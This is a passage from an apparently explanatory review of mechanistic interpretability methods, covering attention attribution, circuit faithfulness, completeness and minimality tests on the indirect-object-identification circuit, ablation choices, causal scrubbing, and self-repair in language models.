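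A small circuit helps only if people can interpret the signals in it. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a description of each signal and tested whether another model matched the description to text that strongly triggered the signal more often than to random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three.

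Pair attributions can also leave part of a score unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's scores into the parts that come from two recovered features, one for an item's order and one for its wording, and a part that neither explains. Like an error node, this last part measures how much is missing but doesn't identify it.

### Replacing or retraining the attention layers

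Many behaviours are probably spread over several heads, so explaining the heads one by one is risky. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence from multi-token transcoders, which extend transcoders to attention. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another, using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Versions that restricted every feature to a single head needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Because these transcoders take the patterns from the original model, they can show how information moves but not why a head attends where it does.

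Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn the patterns directly. They trained sets of query and key features in which each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature, which would remove the quadratic number of pairs. With simple features, they could not reproduce the original patterns well while keeping few features active, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

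In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University announced Complete Replacement Models in its software library, *Llamascopium*. These models combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a trained substitute for the attention layers. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but each copies only one kind of information and few are active at once. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs of this kind for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. Attention features appear as nodes, and each node lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Anyone with a browser can use the method. The listed pairs explain why Lorsa attends to a word, but because Lorsa is an approximation, a separate test is needed to check whether the original heads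 attend to it for the same reason.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid a substitute by splitting the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the originals. They train the parts so that only a few matter on any input and removing the others does little harm, even in the most damaging combination the training procedure can find. In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the parts of the attention layers typically span several heads. One part of a query matrix responds to some forms of the verb "to be". Together with a particular part of a key matrix, it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. This explains the detection in terms of the weights that compute it, though in a model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

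Another option is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 with a penalty on the number of connections between words. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed active, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. Explaining 90% of an edge in an attribution graph then took about 16 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer heads.

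For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys of these five heads. Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar French prompt, but the match is only partial, because in the French case the "opposite" features acted mainly through the queries. The two studies used different models, and retraining may also have changed the mechanism, so a circuit found in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the original.

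### Questions that fixed attention can and cannot answer

With attention fixed, a researcher can work out how much each word and earlier feature contributed to a feature's total on one prompt. For the first prompt in the table above, A supplied 2.9. Those amounts may not predict what would happen after a change, because queries, keys and values all come from the same residual stream, so changing it can also change the attention pattern.

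Suppose that removing a feature at A halves the amount that A can add, from 4 to 2, and also lowers A's score from 2 to 1. With the weights fixed, the feature's total should fall from 2.9 to 1.5. In the full model, A and B now have equal scores, so the weight on A drops to 0.5 and the total to 1.0. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits changes of this kind exactly:

change in output = (change in values × new weights) + (old values × change in weights)

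In the example, the first part is −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 and the second is 4 × −0.23, or about −0.9. Nearly half of the fall comes from the change in attention, which a frozen graph cannot represent. The first part also differs from the frozen prediction of −1.5 because that prediction uses the old attention weights.

A frozen graph therefore can't show why a feature received its input from one word and not another, or whether it would receive the same input if the prompt were worded differently. A missing edge also isn't evidence that an earlier feature has no influence, since the feature may act through a key or a query. Interventions that keep the patterns fixed miss the same influences. Researchers can measure how much they miss by making each change twice, once with the patterns fixed and once with the model free to recompute them. This would test whether, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect,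 the word "National" in the acronym prompt matters mainly through attention. If they are right, altering the features on that word should barely affect "DAG" when the patterns are fixed but clearly affect it when the model recomputes them.

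## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the network

Interventions on an attribution graph change a few features and let the rest of the model run. The standard test of a circuit does the opposite. Researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and compare the output with the full model's. Hamblin and colleagues did this for single features in vision models, with zeros in place of the pruned kernels. In language models, the circuit usually has to reproduce an answer, and the substitute values are often not zeros. The test takes five steps:

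1. Choose a task and write a set of prompts for it.
2. Choose a number that measures how strongly the model favours the right answer.
3. Run the full model on the prompts and record this number.
4. Run the model again, replacing the activation of every part outside the circuit with a substitute value. The parts inside the circuit compute as usual, from whatever inputs now reach them.
5. Compare the two numbers.

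The number is often a logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and if it is 2, the right answer is e², or about 7, times as likely as the wrong one.

### Finding the right name in GPT-2 Small

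Much of the work on these tests uses one circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model ranked the right name higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

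Their circuit contains 26 heads, each acting at particular word positions. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit also includes two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, and backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are ablated.

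To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average on similar prompts that contain three unrelated names, where no name is the right answer. They calculated the averages separately for each template, so the substitutes kept the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name came twice. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, reproducing 87% of the model's performance. But the researchers left every MLP layer in place, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads and the MLP layers together. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

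Faithfulness can be written as a gap or as a share. With F(M) for the full model's average score on the task and F(C) for the circuit's, Wang and colleagues use the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. Others use a normalised share:

normalised faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Suppose the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1. The circuit's share of the model's score is 75% before normalising but 67% after, because one of its three points remains even when everything is ablated. A normalised share of 0 means the circuit does no better than ablating everything, and 1 means it matches the model.

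### Two routes to the same answer

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which run side by side. The model gives the right answer if either of them works. Suppose the score is 4 when at least one works and 0 otherwise:

| What runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 4 |
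| C₁ alone | 4 |
| Full model without C₁ | 4 |
| Neither circuit | 0 |

C₁ alone matches the model exactly, but the model still works without C₁ because it can use C₂. C₁ is therefore not the whole explanation.

Completeness is meant to rule this out. For every subset K of the circuit, the following difference should be small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

F(C∖K) is the score of the circuit with the parts in K ablated as well, and F(M∖K) is the score of the full model with only K ablated. In the example, setting both C and K to C₁ gives |0 − 4| = 4, so C₁ is incomplete. Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, point out in a LessWrong post that the formula becomes the faithfulness gap when K is empty. A circuit therefore has to be faithful to count as complete, and a poor completeness score may only reflect poor faithfulness.

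The IOI circuit's 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Wang and colleagues tested completeness on random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed these easier checks with small differences from the model. They then built subsets one part at a time, always adding the part that increased the difference most. The circuit failed this hardest check, differing from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The subsets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

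Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so it was closer to the model by that measure. But when they ablated whole classes of heads, the full model kept much more of its performance than the simpler circuit did, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Judging by faithfulness alone would have led to choosing the worse explanation.

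The third criterion, minimality, checks for parts that the circuit doesn't need. For every part v, there should be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which this change is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The test uses K to account for redundancy. In a circuit made of both C₁ and C₂, removing one part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works. If K is C₂, removing the same part with C₂ already removed lowers the score from 4 to 0, so the part counts as necessary. For each head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a K for which removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a low threshold, and some heads contribute little.

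Niels and Iván constructed a toy model in which two different circuits are both faithful, complete and minimal. Node A computes the right answer, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing only one of these two nodes ruins the answer, so the circuit with all three nodes meets the criteria, but so does A alone. Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should test removing groups of nodes as well as single nodes. Their example also makes the circuit of A and the −1 node "incomplete" in a strange sense, since the way to fix it is to remove the −1 node.

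### What the substitute values stand for

The parts of a circuit still need input from the parts that the researcher has ablated. In the sum D + U + b, ablation keeps U, the input from outside the circuit, but fixes it at a value the researcher chooses.

Zero ablation sets each outside activation to zero, a value it may never have in the running model. Mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what the prompts share and removes what varies. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt, typically an edited version of the original with a different right answer. Some researchers add random noise to the model's input and use the resulting activations. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is arbitrary and later parts of the network may depend on the usual level of activity. Zero ablation had also given them noisy results.

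An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A unit in a circuit has a bias of −3 and receives D = 4 from the rest of the circuit. A part outside the circuit supplies 3.5 on this prompt and 3 on average. The unit's activation is 4 + 3.5 − 3 = 4.5, and the task score equals this activation.

| Substitute for the outside part | Value of U | Activation | Share of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
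| Zero | 0 | 1 | 22% |
| Average over prompts | 3 | 4 | 89% |
| Another prompt, with weaker input | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Another prompt, with stronger input | 4 | 5 | 111% |

The circuit is the same in every row. Zero ablation gives the lowest score because the outside part normally supplies a steady input of about 3, which offsets the bias. Whether that steady input belongs in the explanation depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

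Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a real case of this in a model with a known mechanism. A tool called Tracr compiled a short program into the weights of this small transformer, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same on every prompt. The circuit works without this connection under resampling, which leaves the position information unchanged, but needs it under zero ablation, which destroys that information.

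An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, and the three automatic search methods it graded, which used or approximated resampling, all appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the connections needed under resampling and adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the true circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts is not enough to define the best circuit, because the ablation is part of the task. For the IOI sentences, they recommend zero ablation for studies that include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for studies of only how the model picks between names.

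### How the method changes the IOI score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit. The substitute value is one of them. The others are:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or features
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- whether to ablate at every word position or only at those outside the circuit
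- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a run on an edited prompt
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The difference between ablating components and ablating connections matters because a component usually sends its output to many later ones. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C and the connections from A to B and from B to C. If a researcher ablates only the components outside the circuit, A can still influence C directly, although the circuit has no such connection. Ablating the connections outside the circuit removes this direct influence, because C then receives a substitute value in place of A's output while B receives the real one. Since Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, Miller and colleagues argue that it should be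 tested that way.

They repeated the IOI test with several variations on the original method, which had given 87%:

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections, not whole components | Substantially higher |
| Take values from another prompt, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Calculate averages over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

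Some combinations gave a score above 100%, and others gave a score below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Ablating connections at the positions named in the circuit gave a median well over 100%, which is worrying because this version best matches the original hypothesis. With another method, Wang and colleagues might have had much less confidence in the circuit or included different connections.

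The last row of the table concerns how the score is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit scores 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate this second figure, and a few prompts in the real data had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even when the method is held constant, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues advise reporting the worst cases too.

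*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that reports six checks on a circuit, because the result depends on the ablation used. There is still no agreed standard, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

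### Causal scrubbing

An ablation test checks a list of parts. It doesn't check what the researcher believes those parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the interpretation as well. In outline, it has four steps:

1. State what each part of the circuit computes, and therefore which differences between prompts should matter to it.
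2. Separate every path from the input to the output, so that a change on one path leaves the others alone.
3. Replace each activation with its value on another prompt that should be equivalent according to the hypothesis. For parts that supposedly play no role, any prompt will do.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

For the IOI circuit, the hypothesis might be that S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. If so, the model should still answer "Mary" when their output on the sentence about Mary and John is replaced with their output on one about Anna and Paul, as long as the repeated name is in the same place. The swap should do some harm, however, because Wang and colleagues found that these heads also pass on which name was repeated, though its position matters more. An ordinary ablation test would not reveal the mistake, since it leaves the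 S-Inhibition Heads untouched.

The method favours vague hypotheses. Under a hypothesis in which every detail of every part matters, no two prompts are equivalent, so nothing changes and the test is passed trivially. A good result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allows many swaps. The approach is also often impractical, according to Miller and colleagues, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. They left path-level tests out of their own experiments.

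### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness score means little without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were Tracr programs with known mechanisms. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

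Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: For each prompt, the researchers check whether the circuit or the full model gets the higher score on the task. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins lies outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: They ablate the circuit and keep everything else. If the circuit held all the relevant information, the score of the remainder should be unrelated to the model's score on the same prompt. To judge this, they measure how strongly the two are related, then shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times and see whether the real relationship is stronger than the shuffled ones.
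- Minimality: They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. Thousands of repetitions show how large a change to expect from a connection that doesn't matter. The circuit fails if the effect of removing one of its own connections does not stand out from these.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
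| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two trained circuits that passed any test come from very small transformers. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss violations.

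The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, although it is nearly a perfect copy, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

Removing connections one after another showed that the larger circuits could lose many of them and stay faithful, about half for the greater-than circuit and about a fifth for the IOI circuit. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result that every head matters. They tested heads, often after removing other heads that could do the same job, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit intact.

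Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researchers drew 100 random circuits and counted how many were less faithful than it. The circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass, which is strong evidence that it beats at least 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the connections. The published circuits are therefore far better than chance, even though most of them fail the strict tests.

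The other flexible test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating an equally large random selection from the rest of the model. Ablating the circuit did more damage for all four trained circuits. But when the substitute values came from an edited prompt rather than being zeros, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating just the circuit for IOI and greater-than. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

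### Scores above 1

An isolated circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the model it came from, as Andrade and colleagues found in AlexNet. The usual explanation is that the omitted parts reduced the model's preference for that answer. If a circuit adds 5 to the logit difference and everything else subtracts 3, the model's logit difference is 2, the circuit's is 5, and the score is 5/2 = 2.5.

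If the omitted parts instead add 3 and subtract 3, the score is exactly 1, even though the circuit leaves out two strong influences on the answer. A score well above 1 suggests that the circuit is missing something, but a score of 1 doesn't show that it is complete.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reported one of the most extreme scores. Hanna and Mueller studied garden path sentences, which lead readers to expect a different structure from the one they turn out to have. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma suggests that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that affect the choice between such continuations in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and found a circuit of 65 features for sentences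 of this type. The circuit's normalised faithfulness was 3.48. Measured relative to the fully ablated model, the isolated circuit's preference was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's.

Hanna and Mueller think they probably missed many important features that push towards the comma. As they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score approached 1 slowly and unsteadily, and getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. Their calculation may also have raised the score, because they averaged the ratio over individual sentences, and there were only 24 of this type. A few sentences with a small denominator could raise such an average considerably, as the IOI data show.

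A circuit for another type of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", had 155 features and a score of only 0.20. Together, the two results suggest that the same selection rule can omit mostly suppressing features for one task and mostly supporting features for another. Accordingly, Hanna and Mueller claim to have described only the most influential features of the mechanism, not all of it.

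In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how a much larger model, Qwen3-4B, learns a labelling task from examples in its prompt. The prompt might contain a dozen sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. To test the circuit, they kept a set of named heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of all other heads at the final position with values from another prompt.

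| Heads kept at the final position | Margin with labels like "foo" and "bar" | Margin with rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the second row as about 60% of the margin, but the table gives 49% for the first kind of label and 59% for the second. The larger set includes 110 heads that the researchers added after studying meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". On its own, this set more than doubles the model's margin. The researchers attribute this to heads they call brakes, which lower the score of the label the model saw most recently. Some brakes belong to the circuit, but most of the late heads outside it also act as brakes on balance, so removing them raises the margin.

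Gao and Gao take the result to mean that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. That is reasonable if the question is whether the named heads can do the task. But the larger set is worse at reproducing the model. It misses the model's margin by 0.89 and 1.26, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the smaller set. Strictly speaking, the unnamed components that weaken the answer are outside influences, because they are not in the circuit.

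The choice of substitute values mattered a great deal in this experiment too. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the margin fell to about −0.8 whether they kept the named heads, a random set of the same size, or no heads at all. They attribute this to the size of the disturbance, since the ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than averages over similar prompts. In an early version of the resampling test, they drew substitutes from prompts with different labels, which moved some results by as much as the model's entire margin. The test replaces activations only at the last position and runs the rest of the prompt as normal, so the result covers how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them.

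### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and automatic search methods optimise it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. It used four published circuits, including IOI and greater-than, from trained language models, and ten small models whose mechanisms were known in advance. It compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage.

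Each circuit received two scores, each from a separate set of 100 prompts. Faithfulness measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. The behaviour score measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's or, on the greater-than task, the share of correct years. A pair of circuits was misranked when the one with the better behaviour score had the lower faithfulness.

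Geng and colleagues began without a search method, making variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its parts for random parts from outside it. When values from other prompts replaced the removed parts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of variants on the four language-model tasks. Zero ablation gave much worse results in some cases, with 53.4% of the greater-than pairs misranked, no better than chance. In these misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher had a behaviour score about 25 percentage points lower on average.

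They then ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each of the 14 tasks. With values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the method. Scores based on logit differences or probability differences had similar error rates, so changing the formula doesn't solve the problem.

The losses were small, though, averaging between 0.9 and 2 percentage points for the four methods, so most of these mistakes were between circuits of nearly equal quality. The behaviour score also comes from an ablated model, with values from other prompts, so it does not directly measure how well a circuit describes the normal computation. The two scores can also disagree for a harmless reason. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The first has much closer probabilities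 but the wrong answer, while the second has the right answer but far too much confidence, so it isn't obvious that the second is the better explanation.

Geng and colleagues' last experiment is more informative about the cause. They suspected that the substitutes change the conditions in which the circuit works, and that this affects some circuits less than others for reasons unrelated to the model's real mechanism. They selected 100 misranked pairs whose behaviour scores differed by at least half a percentage point. For each pair, they left both circuits unchanged and restored the real values of some ablated connections. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, and counted a selection as successful only if it also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They found a successful selection for 96 pairs.

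With so many attempts, chance probably helped in some cases, especially where the two faithfulness scores were close. But the corrections were often small. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of ablated connections was enough, where a group is all the ablated inputs to one component. This typically meant restoring a single group of 17 connections. Geng and colleagues suggest that such inputs may support or stabilise the circuit without carrying out the task themselves, and that search methods should record which of these inputs a circuit depends on.

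## Backup components and suppressed features

Some influences from outside a circuit are hard to see because they have no visible effect while the model runs normally. A component may seem to do nothing until another component fails, and a feature may matter because something suppresses it.

### AND, OR and additive connections

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections by how the receiving part combines its inputs. Suppose part B takes input from A₁ and A₂. In an AND gate, B responds only if both inputs are present. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an additive gate, which they call an ADDER, each input contributes its own amount.

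Redundant components act as inputs to an OR gate. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the response. The model with two identical circuits, which Wang and colleagues used to explain completeness, is a large OR gate.

Chen and colleagues built all three gates in a tiny transformer. Two attention heads output fixed numbers, and a unit computes a result from their sum x:

AND: max(0, x − 1)

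OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

ADDER: max(0, x)

Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER. Researchers can test the inputs by noising or denoising. Noising replaces one part's activation in a normal run with a corrupted value, here zero. Denoising restores one part's normal value in a run where every part has its corrupted value.

| Gate | Both inputs present | Noising: A₁ removed | Denoising: only A₁ restored | Both inputs removed | Inputs that noising reveals | Inputs that denoising reveals |
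|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | Both |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Both | Both |

Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. One common method removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal does no harm. It deletes whichever of A₁ and A₂ it tests first, because the other is still in place, and then keeps the other. A faster method uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place. It finds neither input, because the output of the OR gate stays at 1 when x moves slightly from 2.

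Half of an OR gate is enough for perfect faithfulness, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit favors leaving out the other half.

### Combining the two interventions

Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising, and count a connection as important if either intervention has an effect. Comparing the circuits from the two interventions also sorts the connections into three types. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find are additive.

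They added this combination to three search methods and ran them on GPT-2 Small, using IOI, greater-than and a grammar task in which the model must complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". For each method, they compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing circuits found with the combination damaged the model's answers more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as one would expect from the toy example.

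The combined circuits were also more consistent. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 5,000-connection IOI circuits found by a method that learns which connections to keep, pairs from noising alone disagreed on about 510 more connections than pairs from the combined search. One would expect this if noising picks one half of each OR gate more or less at random.

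The gates the search found in the IOI circuit also make sense. OR gates almost always join parts that do the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. AND gates usually join parts with different jobs. For instance, an induction head needs input from both a head that detects repeated words and a head that records the previous word.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, except with the gradient method, where they were more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing work. They measure completeness by the damage from removing a circuit, which is a looser criterion than that of Wang and colleagues. The labels are also approximate. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some additive connections will look like parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues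 assume that the noising and denoising circuits should be the same size.

### Later parts that compensate

Both inputs of an OR gate can be active all the time. Later components in a language model can also change their output after an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do this in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

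In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers react.

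For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that had been raising it.

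In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributed 1.0 to the answer's logit, removing it would lower that logit by only about 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their models included several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2 as well as Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

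self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly across tokens. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda do not give a single figure for the share restored, because dividing by small direct effects produces extreme values. The 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues is therefore best read as a result for whole layers on factual prompts.

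### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to keep backups. Dropout can't explain the Chinchilla result, because that model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would have a similar effect.

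Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation denominator falls from S to S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The model recovers 0.19 of the 0.5, although no later head or neuron has compensated.

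Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The amount restored also depends on the value substituted for the head's output. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the normalisation scale S shrank every time with zero ablation and 91% of the time with values from other text. Some self-repair is therefore a side effect of the ablation, and researchers can reduce it by avoiding zeros or holding S fixed.

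Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose that an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of the effect of a removed head. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a diagram with one fixed backup neuron would usually be wrong.

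Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, in which each layer improves on a provisional answer. A later head would then do a job whenever no earlier head has done it. As evidence, they found that the backup heads from the IOI circuit also copy names in ordinary text, with no ablation. But some basic heads, including induction heads, do not seem to have backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this apparent repair is an influence that was present all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the answer. Instead of simply removing a neuron's signal, they varied it with a dial λ, which is 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for its value on the opposite statement. A later part that switches on only in an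 emergency should stay flat for a while and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

contribution of the later part = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it follows the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the part contributes 0 in the normal model and 1 when the signal is gone. It looks irrelevant at first and then appears to become active, but its connection to the neuron never changed. Ahmad and colleagues call parts with a negative γ "counterweights".

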